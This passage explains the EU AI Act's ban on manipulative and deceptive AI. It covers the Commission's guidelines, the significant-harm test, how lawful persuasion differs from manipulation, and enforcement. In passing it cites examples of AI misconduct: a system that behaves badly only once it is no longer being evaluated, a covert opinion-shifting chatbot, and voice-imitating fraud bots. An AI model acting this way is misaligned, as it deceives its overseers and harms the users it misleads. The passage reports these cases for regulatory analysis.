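Their examples of subliminal techniques include misdirection, a form of distraction in which a system draws attention to one thing to keep people from noticing another. They describe deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information, and cite a court ruling that even accurate information can mislead consumers, depending on how a business presents it. A true but misleading statement could therefore count as deceptive, though simply staying silent fits the description less well.

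Unlike the usual definition of deceiving, the ban applies even if nobody intended to deceive. A system may learn deceptive techniques in training because they improve its performance. The European Commission gives the example of a system that recognises when someone is evaluating it and behaves badly only afterwards. But a chatbot that incidentally makes something up may fall outside the ban, particularly if its provider has warned users, added safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

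The requirement of significant harm excludes much deception from the ban. A chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to defraud someone could be covered. A company that sends its staff fake phishing emails as training deceives them but does them no serious harm, so the ban would not apply. The harm may be physical, psychological or financial, and the factors in the guidelines are how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

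Lawful persuasion also falls outside the ban. The guidelines describe it as open about its aims, based on relevant and accurate information, and respectful of people's ability to make up their own minds. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason. But a shop manipulates customers if it secretly reads their emotions to offer them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. A language course may use subliminal techniques if its users know about them and freely agree.

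Whether influence counts as persuasion or manipulation therefore depends more on its method than on the size of its effect. By the guidelines' criteria, the covert chatbot in the eight-week experiment looks more manipulative than the openly persuasive conversation, although it changed opinions far less. But an effect that small would probably not count as a material distortion of behaviour, let alone significant harm.

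The ban has applied since February 2025, but authorities have been able to enforce it only since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026), with a lower ceiling for smaller businesses. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems but did not affect the August changes, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, which has applied since 2 December 2026.

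The Commission's AI Office enforces the ban on manipulation when the same company provides both the AI system and the general-purpose model behind it, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities are responsible for most other systems. Member states had until August 2025 to name their authorities and contact points, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that in March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27.

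In May, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) said that member states still had too little practical experience to judge how well the regulation's bans work. Stakeholders had raised concerns about AI companions and about "dark patterns" (interface designs that trick or pressure users). The Commission thinks the existing bans cover the most harmful dark patterns and may cover companions that manipulate or deceive their users. It plans to keep monitoring both.
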